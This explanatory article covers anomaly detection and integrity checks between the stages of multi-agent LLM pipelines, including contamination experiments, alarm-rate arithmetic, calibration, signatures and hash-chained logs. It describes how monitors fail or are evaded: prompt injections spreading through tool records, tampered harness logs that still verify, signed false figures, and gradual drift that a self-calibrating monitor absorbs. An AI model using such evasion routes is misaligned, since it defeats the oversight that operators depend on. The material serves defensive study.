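# Anomaly detection between the stages of multi-agent AI pipelines

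## Multi-agent pipelines and the checks between their stages

A multi-agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents in which each agent works on the previous agent's output. Anomaly detection between the stages means inspecting each output before the next agent receives it and deciding what to do with any that look wrong. The agents run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they do more on their own than chatbots do. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) lists four abilities of agents: receiving instructions and outside data, planning and carrying out multiple steps, calling tools or running code, and updating a memory based on what happened.

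*ACIArena* (2026), an evaluation of attacks that spread from agent to agent, describes a multi-agent system as a set of agents and a set of one-way links. A link from A to B means that A can send messages to B. Each agent receives messages from upstream, generates a new one and sends it downstream. Together, the agents and links form a communication graph. A pipeline's graph is a line, but other shapes are common. In Microsoft's Magentic-One, which *DiLLS* (2026) uses as an example, a central orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code.

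The running example is the four-agent pipeline that Singh and Pawar built for *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026). A researcher extracts exact figures from a company's regulatory filings, an analyst uses them to compute yearly changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the narrative for internal consistency. Each later agent receives only its predecessor's text, so the reviewer never has the filings. A handoff is the passing of one agent's output to the next agent or stage.

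Singh and Pawar illustrate the danger with an example in which the researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. Every later agent does its job: the analyst computes an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer approves a coherent report.

### How a bad handoff arises

The wrong figure could have reached the analyst because the researcher is a compromised agent, meaning one whose outputs serve an attacker or an unauthorised goal, whatever the cause. A filing might contain hidden instructions that the model follows (a prompt injection), someone might have tampered with one of the researcher's tools, or the model might have learned an unintended goal in training. Alternatively, the researcher could have produced the right figure, and someone could have altered the message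 in transit or sent a forgery in the researcher's name. The wrong figure could also be an honest error that involved no attacker.

OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, makes similar distinctions in its list for agentic applications, which has separate entries for spoofed messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The match is loose because an attack can cascade as easily as a mistake can.

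*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines another kind of honest error, in which requirements weaken as they pass from one agent to another. For example, an upstream agent may establish that sharing a document outside the company needs a security review, and that nobody has approved it yet. The next agent may still have that information but send the document anyway, because the handoff presented the requirement as background rather than as a condition. The paper distinguishes between information that remains available to the next agent and information that still directs what it does. A check that looks only for missing or false statements would not catch this error.

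The source of an error matters because attacks and mistakes call for different remedies. A digital signature can prove that nobody changed a message on the way, but a compromised researcher can still sign a false figure. Comparing the figure with the original filing catches the error whatever its cause, provided the checker has the filing. Some responses that make sense against an attacker, such as cutting the researcher off from the team, are excessive for a mistake.

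### Contamination along a four-stage pipeline

The obvious place for a check is the end of the pipeline, where there is one output to inspect and somebody is about to rely on it. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) gives an idea of what has happened by then. Wang built a pipeline of planner, executor, specialist and validator, using one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, for all four roles, with different instructions and a separate working context for each. Wang planted unwanted content only at the planner, so any that appeared later had crossed a handoff. The five scenarios came from types that included false facts, standing preferences (such as always recommending a certain programming language) and overriding instructions. Wang ran each scenario with twenty task variants under three regimes (no checks, and two kinds of check at every handoff), for 300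 runs in all. A separate model judged whether each agent's output had adopted the planted content.

In the 100 runs without checks, the planner's output showed contamination in 40, the executor's in 47, the specialist's in 72 and that of the validator, the last agent, in 75.

The planted content appeared in 75 final outputs but only 40 planner outputs, so in at least 35 runs the judge found none in the planner's output and it appeared at a later stage. It must have travelled in a less visible form. Wang names shared tool records, returned tool calls and ordinary messages as possible routes. The experiment is therefore an argument against checking only at the end or only once at the start.

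Both kinds of check greatly reduced contamination of the final output. Comparing each output with a trusted reference reduced it from 75% to zero, and an anomaly detector with adjustable thresholds reduced it to 4%. At least one agent still showed contamination in 60 of 100 runs under either regime, so the checks contained the problem but did not prevent it. Wang acknowledges that the zero is an upper bound on performance, because the references dated from before the injection and a working pipeline would rarely have such references. Wang also reports no utility figures, so the amount of good work lost to the checks is unknown. The hundred runs per regime used only five scenarios and one model, which was already old in 2026. The rise from 40% to 75% is specific to those injections and could be steeper or flatter in other pipelines.

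Wang did not test a final check by itself. Singh and Pawar did, using ordinary errors instead of attacks. They planted 346 wrong numbers across 140 financial questions immediately after the researcher's stage and counted how many survived into the final report. With no checks, 60.7% survived, and with a check after the reviewer only, 58.4% did. When the same check ran at every handoff, comparing numbers with reference values and passing corrections to the next agent, 16.2% survived. Of the 140 reports, 28 were free of planted errors with the check after the reviewer only, and 96 were with checks at every handoff.

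Part of this large gap comes from the trial's design. The end check could detect errors but had little chance to reduce their survival, because no agent remained to receive a correction. A final check with the power to withhold the report or send it back would have scored better. The trial does show that early checks made repair possible while the pipeline was still running. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of the planted numbers, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. Early checks also help because errors become harder to recognise as later agents rework them, and because agents with tools can act before a final check runs, for example by sending an email that the check cannot recall.

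Errors do not always grow along a chain. Even without checks, nearly 40% of Singh and Pawar's planted numbers disappeared before the end. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains with three different models. In three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Their agents received the original question and all earlier outputs, whereas Singh and Pawar's received only the previous agent's text. That difference may well explain much of the disagreement, though nobody has tested this directly. If it does, the case for checks at handoffs is strongest where each handoff discards information and where someone has deliberately planted the error.

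### What a checkpoint can do

A checkpoint is a place in a handoff where an inspector examines an output before delivery. The inspector may be a fixed rule, a model that reads the message, a statistical detector or a person. Any inspector needs a range of responses beyond approving or rejecting the output.

The mildest response a checkpoint can make to an agent's output is to pass it on unchanged. The checkpoint can also flag the output, so that an analyst agent, for example, receives a researcher agent's figure with a warning attached. Discounting the output makes sense when several researchers report on the same company, because the analyst can give one of them less weight. That weight often comes from a trust score, which summarises how reliable an agent has been and is updated from its record. The checkpoint can also quarantine the output or the agent that produced it, which means holding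 the output or isolating the agent until a further decision. It can discard the output altogether. Removing a message or a whole communication link, so that other agents never receive what it carried, is called pruning. Finally, the checkpoint can escalate the case to a person or to a slower and more capable model.

A check that holds work may also send it back. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tests gates that reopen an agent's work when the agent tries to finish, and a separate critic model that returns its findings so the work can be revised before it is accepted.

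The right choice depends on the shape of the team and on what happens after the alarm. In a linear pipeline with one researcher, discarding that agent's output stops the report, while a team with five researchers can lose one and continue. Singh and Pawar's checks refuted a figure and sent the next agent an instruction to use the correct one, but in 87 of 266 interventions the wrong figure disappeared without being replaced. This left gaps in the reports, and their quality score was 3.93 out of 5, against 4.44 with the end check. However, the score measured only internal consistency, not accuracy.

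### From intrusion detection to language

The idea behind most of these checks is about forty years old. Denning (1987) described a system for detecting break-ins and other abuse of a computer in real time. It is based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in the audit records, the computer's log of who did what. The system keeps profiles of how subjects, such as users, normally behave towards objects, such as files, expressed as metrics and statistical models. Rules build these profiles from the audit records and flag behaviour that does not fit them. The model carries over to a pipeline with little change if agents replace users, and tools and fellow agents replace files.

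Anomaly detection has the same main weakness in multi-agent pipelines as elsewhere, which is that it looks for outputs or behaviour that depart from the expected pattern, whether harmful or not. A research agent that suddenly cites a new kind of document is anomalous but may be doing excellent work, while a false cost figure in the usual format is harmful but may not be anomalous. The literature does not use the word "anomaly" consistently. *Agent System Operations*, a survey by Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), uses it for any event that disrupts a task or prevents its completion, which would include the false figure and exclude the new document. The survey also argues that conventional detection from logs is inadequate for failures peculiar to agents, such as an invented plan for dividing up the work.

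Anomalies are harder to detect in language than in network traffic. A network packet has fixed fields, such as an address, a size and a time, that a program can count. A message between agents can express the same content in many ways, and an agent that is working normally rarely produces the same text twice. Many detectors therefore convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. This handles paraphrase but helps less with the Boeing report, where the true and false sentences differ by only one number and so will usually lie close together too.

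Keyword matching is a worse check. In the *Persistent Semantic Entities* experiments, a keyword detector had an 83% false-positive rate on planted false facts, measured against the judge model's labels. It flagged the model's corrections because they mentioned the false fact. For example, a reply explaining that the capital of France is Paris and not Lyon contains the word "Lyon". The detector and the judge agreed more than 95% of the time on planted preferences, personas and instructions.

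### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose that a checkpoint after the researcher inspects 200 outputs, of which 20 are compromised. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised outputs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good outputs | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of compromised outputs that the check lets through, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of good outputs that it flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%. In studies that plant honest errors instead of attacks, the miss rate is the share of wrong outputs let through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs flagged.

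Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the checkpoint raises an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random compromised output as more suspicious than a random good one. The table gives 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs. If the compromised output has the higher score in 3,240 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC does not measure how many good outputs a particular threshold would stop.

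The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets the intended result. If the 20 compromised outputs came from 20 attacked runs, and the attacker succeeded in 3 of the 4 runs where the check missed the compromised output, the rate is 15%. The rate can be lower than the miss rate because a message that gets past the check may still have no effect. A low rate is hard to attribute to the checkpoint unless it is known how often the attack works on an unprotected pipeline.

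Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are compromised, here 16 of 25, or 64%. The other 36% of alarms are false, and that share rises as compromised outputs become rarer. People easily confuse it with the false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs that trigger an alarm, which is only 5% in the table. Singh and Pawar give their checks a "false positive rate" of 0.4%, because 1 of 266 interventions refuted a correct value. That is a share of flags, so it corresponds to a precision of 99.6%. To get the false-alarm rate, they would have to divide by the number of correct values the checks inspected.

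## Theory: how rare compromises make most alarms false

Precision falls as compromised outputs become rarer, even if the detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The share of all outputs that are compromised is called the base rate, and it was 10% in the invented table of 200 outputs.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the drop. Call the base rate b, the share of compromised outputs that the check catches c (one minus the miss rate), and the false-alarm rate f. A randomly chosen output is compromised and flagged with probability b × c. It is good and flagged with probability (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first of these as a share of both:

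precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a company's pipelines make 10,000 handoffs a day, 10 of which carry compromised outputs. A checkpoint inspects every handoff, catches 84.1% of the compromised outputs and flags 7.3% of the good ones. He, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured these rates in *To trust or not to trust* for one attack on a chain of agents solving mathematics problems. The expected daily numbers are as follows.

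| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised outputs | 8.4 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Good outputs | 729.3 | 9,260.7 | 9,990 |
| Total | 737.7 | 9,262.3 | 10,000 |

The precision is 8.4 / 737.7, or about 1.1%. Someone who checked the alarms in random order would open about 88 for each real compromise.

Even if the checkpoint caught all 10 compromised outputs, precision would rise only to 1.4% if it still flagged 7.3% of the good ones. Reaching 50% precision with the original catch rate would require cutting false alarms to 8.4 a day, a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, nearly 90 times lower than 7.3%.

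The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is compromised are 1 to 999. An alarm is 84.1 / 7.3 = 11.5 times as likely on a compromised output as on a good one. Multiplying the initial odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, gives odds of 11.5 to 999 after an alarm, which is again a probability of 1.1%. The alarm makes a compromise about eleven times as probable as before, but the probability is still low because it started at 0.1%. An output that passes the check has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of being compromised, compared with 1 in 1,000 before.

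### The argument from intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about detecting computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. The paper introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

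He then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, producing a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belonged to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% are genuine. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, not by how well it recognises intrusions.

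He also considered how many false alarms a person would tolerate. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. When he compared his requirement with published test results, the anomaly detectors in his small sample had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, although a few other detectors came close to meeting it.

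Axelsson acknowledged that his figures for the installation were assumptions, and so are the 10 compromised handoffs in 10,000. That base rate is 50 times higher than his, so a checkpoint can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate than his detector could. The problem still has the same structure. Security researchers have been slow to absorb this problem, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

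Anomaly detection also struggled outside the laboratory for reasons other than rarity. Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why it was so popular in network security research but so rare in working networks. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things nobody has seen before. Ordinary network traffic also varies a great deal, so an unusual event is often harmless, and every mistake wastes an analyst's time or lets an attacker in. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes Sommer and Paxson as placing the problem outside the "closed-world assumption" of most machine learning, which is roughly that the training data cover every kind of case that will come up later. Agents that write free text and pick up new tools seem at least as far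 from a closed world as network traffic is.

### Why laboratory precision is too high

Researchers usually test detectors on data with many attacks, which is a reasonable way to measure the miss rate but a poor way to estimate precision. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or abnormally behaving agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad runs, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

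They then tested several detectors of their own at lower attack rates. One that combined tool use with general features of behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879. With a threshold fixed on training data, it caught 77.1% of attacked runs and flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. If 0.1% are attacks, as in the example of 10,000 handoffs, its precision is 0.4%.

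Precision also depends on the kinds of harmless runs a pipeline produces. The same detector flagged 11.8% of plainly benign runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were plainly benign and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both the attack rate and what kinds of harmless runs were included.

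Even a much more discriminating detector raises mostly false alarms at this base rate. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for prompt injections, one detector had a precision of 89.3% when one input in ten was an injection and 7.0% when one in a thousand was. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 75, compared with 11.5 in the worked example. For half its alarms to be correct at one in a thousand, a detector would need a ratio of 999.

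AUROC hides the problem because most of the thresholds it averages over would raise far too many false alarms to handle. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction. But at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so.

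It is more useful to set a limit on false alarms that people can handle and measure how many attacks the detector catches within it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), which studies language models that sort security alerts, reports its results this way. Its complete system kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day. In the worked example, a limit of 10 false alarms a day would mean a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

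### Several checks on one run

A pipeline run passes several checkpoints, and one false alarm may be enough to interrupt it. If four checks each have a false-alarm rate of 7.3% and their errors are independent, a clean run passes all four with probability 0.927⁴ = 0.738, so about 26% of clean runs raise at least one false alarm. According to Gao, a 5% false-alarm rate would affect 40% of clean tasks with ten opportunities for an alarm and 64% of those with twenty.

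The checks' errors are probably not independent. Four checks that use the same model and instructions will tend to object to the same things, such as an odd format that the researcher agent introduces and the later agents keep. Gao points out that, if nothing is known about how the errors are related, the share of clean runs flagged can lie anywhere between the rate for one check and the sum of the rates for all of them. Here that range is 7.3% to 29.2%. The lower figure applies if the four checks always flag the same clean runs, and the upper figure applies if no clean run raises more than one alarm.

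Correlated errors therefore mean that the checks interrupt fewer clean runs, but they also make additional checks less useful. If four checks each had an independent 84.1% chance of catching a compromise, only about 1 in 1,600 compromises would escape all four. Real checks share blind spots. In Singh and Pawar's trial, all three checks together caught barely more of the planted numbers than the first check alone, whereas three independent checks as good as the first would have caught 98.5%. The comparison is inexact because some numbers had already disappeared or been corrected before the later checks ran, but the result gives little support to the idea that misses are independent.

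These figures assume that any single alarm stops the run. A designer could instead send each flagged output to a second check and quarantine it only if both checks flag it. If their errors were independent and both had the same two rates, the pair would flag 0.53% of good outputs and catch 70.7% of compromised ones. There would be about 53 false alarms and 7 true ones a day, a precision of 12%. Requiring a third such check to flag the output too would raise precision to about 60%, but the checks would then catch only 59% of compromises. If the second check were a copy of the first, precision would stay at 1.1%.

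### Rates per message, per agent and per run

The rates depend on whether handoffs or runs are counted, even when the detector stays the same. Suppose that the 10,000 handoffs belong to 2,500 runs with four handoffs each, and that the 10 compromised outputs occur in 10 different runs. The base rate is then 0.4% of runs instead of 0.1% of handoffs. If errors are independent, the false-alarm rate rises from 7.3% of clean handoffs to 26% of clean runs, so alarms interrupt more than a quarter of the day's clean runs. 87% of compromised runs raise an alarm, though sometimes on the wrong output. Precision is almost unchanged, at about 1.3%.

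Counting by agent can also lower the false-alarm rate. Suppose a system isolates an agent only when more than half of its last 20 messages have raised alarms. If each message from a good agent has an independent 7.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of isolating that agent is about 3 in 100 million. The chance is so low because the rule waits for far more evidence, not because the detector is better, and a compromised agent can keep sending messages during the wait. The 3 in 100 million figure would also be badly wrong for a good agent whose unusual style sets off the detector every time.

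Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and avoided it by treating ten audit records as one event. *Persistent Semantic Entities* counted contamination by run and by stage, while many studies of message scanners count messages. Their percentages can't be ranked together without converting them to the same unit, which requires the number of messages in each run and some knowledge of how the errors are correlated. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool outputs and translating them into blocked tasks, which users notice.

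An average false-alarm rate can also hide much higher rates for a few users or tasks. *ConfGuard* (2026) monitors agents that help plan machine maintenance, checking successive windows of time in each machine's life. In one test, a threshold meant to escalate 5% of clean windows escalated 14%, and the machine at the 90th percentile had a third of its windows escalated.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

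An alarm with a precision of 1.1% may still be worth acting on, depending on how much harm comes from acting on a false alarm compared with ignoring a real one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for a security team. Acting on every signal wastes resources because so many are false, while ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless.

Let C_false be the cost of quarantining a good output, such as the delay and a reviewer's time, and let C_miss be the cost of delivering a compromised one. Let q be the probability that a particular output is compromised, given everything known about it. Quarantining it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false, because the quarantine is a waste only if the output is good. Delivering it has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Quarantine is cheaper when q × C_miss is greater than (1 − q) × C_false, which rearranges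 to:

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. An alarm with a 1.1% chance of being genuine exceeds it, so the checkpoint should quarantine the output. If a miss is only 50 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the same alarm is not worth acting on. Acting on the alarm and ignoring it carry equal expected harm when a miss is about 87 times as harmful as a false alarm.

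The daily totals for the example confirm this. The costs below are in units of one false alarm.

| | A miss costs 200 | A miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 2,000 | 500 |
| Quarantine every flagged output | 1,047 | 809 |

At the higher cost of a miss, quarantining 729 good outputs a day nearly halves the total cost. At the lower cost, it increases the total, and the company would do better to switch the checkpoint off or raise its threshold.

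The result depends heavily on the base rate, which a company will seldom know well. If a miss is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm, acting on these alarms is worthwhile only when more than about 1 in 2,300 handoffs is compromised. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the threshold is about 1 in 580. If attacks come in bursts, acting on the alarms could be too cautious on most days and well worthwhile on a few.

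An output with a suspicion score far above the threshold may have a much higher q than one just above it, so it makes sense to apply the rule to each output separately and not to all alarms together. The score can't be used directly as q, because a score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of compromise. To calculate q, someone has to estimate how often compromised and good outputs receive that score and combine those rates with the base rate.

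The formula assumes that quarantine prevents all the harm and has no drawbacks when the output really is compromised. It also assumes that every false alarm is equally harmful, although the harm from each may grow once reviewers have more alarms than they can read. Attaching a warning to an output, or asking the agent to confirm its figure, is less disruptive than quarantine and can be worthwhile at a lower probability of compromise, as long as it still prevents a good part of the harm. The threshold should also depend on how much harm a missed compromise would do, so an output that triggers a bank transfer justifies a lower one than a draft that a person will read anyway.

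### Setting a threshold from clean runs

So far we have treated the false-alarm rate as given. Conformal calibration finds a threshold that meets a target rate. It uses only good outputs and requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

Suppose a team has scored 999 outputs that it knows to be good and wants a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. When a new output arrives, the checkpoint counts how many of the 999 scores are at least as extreme as the new output's score, and flags the output if the count is 9 or less.

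This works because a good new output from the same source as the 999 clean ones is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. The checkpoint flags it only if it is among the 10 most extreme, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower that probability. In general, with n clean scores, the checkpoint flags an output when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target rate, where k is the number of clean scores at least as extreme as the new one.

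The method needs more clean data when the target is lower. With 99 clean scores and a 1% target, the checkpoint can raise an alarm only when the new score is more extreme than all of them. With fewer than 99, it cannot raise any. At a target of 0.08%, the rate needed for 50% precision in the example, it would need about 1,200 clean scores before it could raise an alarm.

Even then, the 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of clean outputs the team might have collected. For any one set of 999, the true rate is usually between about 0.5% and 1.7%. Smaller sets are less reliable. *PVDetector* (2026), a method for detecting prompt injections, set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 1% using 100 randomly chosen benign queries. If one query in such a sample scores above the threshold, the true rate could be as high as 4.7% at the 95% confidence level.

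Conformal calibration can also account for false alarms compounding over a run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which is about models that control robots, takes the highest score from each successful run and sets the threshold from those maxima. The chance that a new successful run raises any alarm is then at most the chosen level. The same approach would work for a pipeline with four checkpoints if their scores were on a common scale, even if their errors were not independent. However, each run supplies only one score for calibration, so collecting 999 clean scores takes 999 clean runs.

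All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old clean outputs and the new good one were equally likely to come in any order. The assumption fails if the company replaces the model behind an agent, adds a tool or starts giving the pipeline a different kind of task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), another study of robot control, acknowledges that the assumption holds only approximately when the robot meets tasks that were absent from the calibration data.

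In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce a result like the 18.7% less than 0.2% of the time, so the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases. Abbasi and colleagues, who used another method to set thresholds on training data, saw a bigger change. Their combined detector had a false-alarm rate of 12% to 32% on subject areas it had trained on, but 50% to 72% on the same areas when it had never encountered their tools.

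Continually adjusting the threshold can keep the alarm rate on target, but *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that a monitor that adapts to harmless gradual change will also adapt to a fault that develops gradually. Its alarm rate will remain exactly on target while the fault goes undetected. An attacker could exploit this by changing an agent's behaviour a little at a time.

Calibrating on clean runs limits false alarms but not misses. A checkpoint that never raises an alarm has a perfect false-alarm rate. For example, *PrefixGuard* (2026) tries to warn of failures before an agent finishes its task, but at a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, 25 of its 48 experimental runs raised no alert on any test case. Successful tasks had reached the highest risk category so often during calibration that every permitted threshold excluded that category.

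### When a test produces no false alarms

Some evaluations report no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, if a detector raises no alarms on n independent clean outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n.

The rule estimates the highest false-alarm rate that would still be plausible after n trials without a false alarm. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n when n is reasonably large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the rule requires 60 clean trials, and Gao's exact calculation requires 59. The trials must be independent, so 59 messages from the same run do not qualify. One of Gao's own tests had only 23 independent clean units, too few to certify even a 10% limit.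 The monitor therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, and Gao did not count the resulting zero as a success.

A checkpoint that raises no false alarms on 100 clean outputs could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, which would mean about 300 false alarms a day in the example. Abbasi and colleagues' detector, which uses the words in an agent's record, flagged none of 825 harmless runs and caught 76.3% of attacked ones. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.36%. At that rate, if 1 run in 1,000 were an attack, its precision would be only 17%. To show that a checkpoint meets the 0.08% needed for even odds in the example, a team would have to test it on about 3,600 independent clean outputs without a false alarm.

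## Formal guarantees: hashes, signatures and fixed rules

Hashes, signatures and fixed rules test exact properties, such as whether a message has changed since the researcher agent sent it, while statistical detectors estimate how suspicious an output looks. The exact tests always produce the same result for the same message. However, they can test only narrow properties and can't determine, for example, whether Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion or $63.1 billion.

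### From a hash to a chained log

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a digest. The widely used function SHA-256 gives a digest of 32 bytes. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest. At the handoff from the researcher to the analyst, a hash check has four steps:

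1. The software running the researcher converts the finished message into bytes and computes their digest.
2. It sends the message to the checkpoint, and sends the digest by a separate, protected route.
3. The checkpoint computes the digest of the bytes that arrived.
4. If the two digests match, the checkpoint delivers the message. Otherwise it holds the message.

A matching digest proves that the message arrived unchanged, provided nobody could tamper with the digest. If the digest is sent with the message, an attacker who changes the message can compute a new digest that matches.

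Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026), in *MIRROR*, get around this by using several routes. With five routes, three carry the message and its digest, and two carry only the digest. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes deliver the same digest. In their tests, tampering never succeeded when the attacker controlled fewer than half of the routes and always succeeded otherwise, which they acknowledge follows from the design. Real routes may not be independent, however. Five routes through one provider give no protection against that provider, and all the routes in the tests shared one backend.

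An HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) needs no protected route, because it mixes a secret key into the hash. The researcher's software computes a tag from the key and the message, and the checkpoint, which holds the same key, repeats the calculation on the message it receives. An attacker without the key cannot produce the right tag for an altered message. A valid tag therefore proves that someone with the key made it for these exact bytes, but not who, since the checkpoint could also have made it. If all four agents share one key, any of them can forge a message from any other.

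The researcher's software creates a digital signature with a private key. Anyone can later verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. A valid signature therefore ties the message to the holder of the private key. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that verification failed in all 900 trials where they changed one byte of signed content and in all 600 where they signed with another agent's key.

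The signature on an old message remains valid, so an attacker could resend last year's figures. Preventing this requires signing something like a task identifier, a sequence number or the time along with the message.

A chained log protects the history of a run as well as single messages. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, which predates AI agents. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row has a sequence number, the hash of the previous row and its own hash, which is computed from the other two and the row's contents. If someone edits the row for the researcher's handoff, its hash no longer matches. If they recompute that hash, it no longer matches the copy in the next row. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recompute every row, so a copy of the latest hash has to be stored where they can't change it. An unbroken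 chain that matches the outside copy proves that nobody has edited, deleted or reordered the rows since that copy was made.

### Why a false figure passes every check

Suppose the researcher is compromised and writes $71.2 billion. Its software computes the digest of the false message, adds a tag, signs it and appends it to the log. At the checkpoint the digest matches, the tag and signature are valid, and the chain is unbroken. The checks have worked correctly. They establish that nobody changed the message (integrity) and that it came from the researcher (origin), but not that it is true. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) makes the same point about a lying agent that signs with its own key. An honest mistake would also pass these checks.

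Logs can also pass verification when they are false or incomplete. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tampered with a harness, the software that runs an agent and records what it does. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of its record, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 false records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains that leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor their hashes, so an incomplete log still passes verification. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

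As a remedy, Dai and colleagues had separate software keep a second record outside the harness. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsehoods. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also showed that one widely used harness had been dropping some of the model's tool calls, even though no one had tampered with it. But the comparison would not expose the researcher's $71.2 billion figure, because both records would contain it.

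Ghosh also requires evidence for what a message claims. The agent's tool calls go through a separate signing service, and each message carries the service's records of the events it mentions. Ghosh tested this system, PCM, on 712 false messages, such as claims that software tests had passed or that a person had approved a refund. Plain A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepted all 712, and Ghosh's models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712. PCM accepted 10 as proven and let through another 76 marked as unproven. All 10 cited real but outdated events, such as a test that passed before the code changed. In the Boeing example, this kind of evidence could prove that the researcher had fetched the filing, but not that it had copied the right number.

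### Errors made before signing

Chen and colleagues measured how much signing helps and where it stops helping. In their pipeline, an orchestrator reads a user's request and lists its requirements, each with a word-for-word quotation and a rule that code can evaluate. Ordinary software signs the list. Two worker agents propose settings, a merger agent combines them into a decision, and code checks the decision against the list. If the decision breaks a requirement, the merger can try once to repair it. If the repair fails, the system refuses to act.

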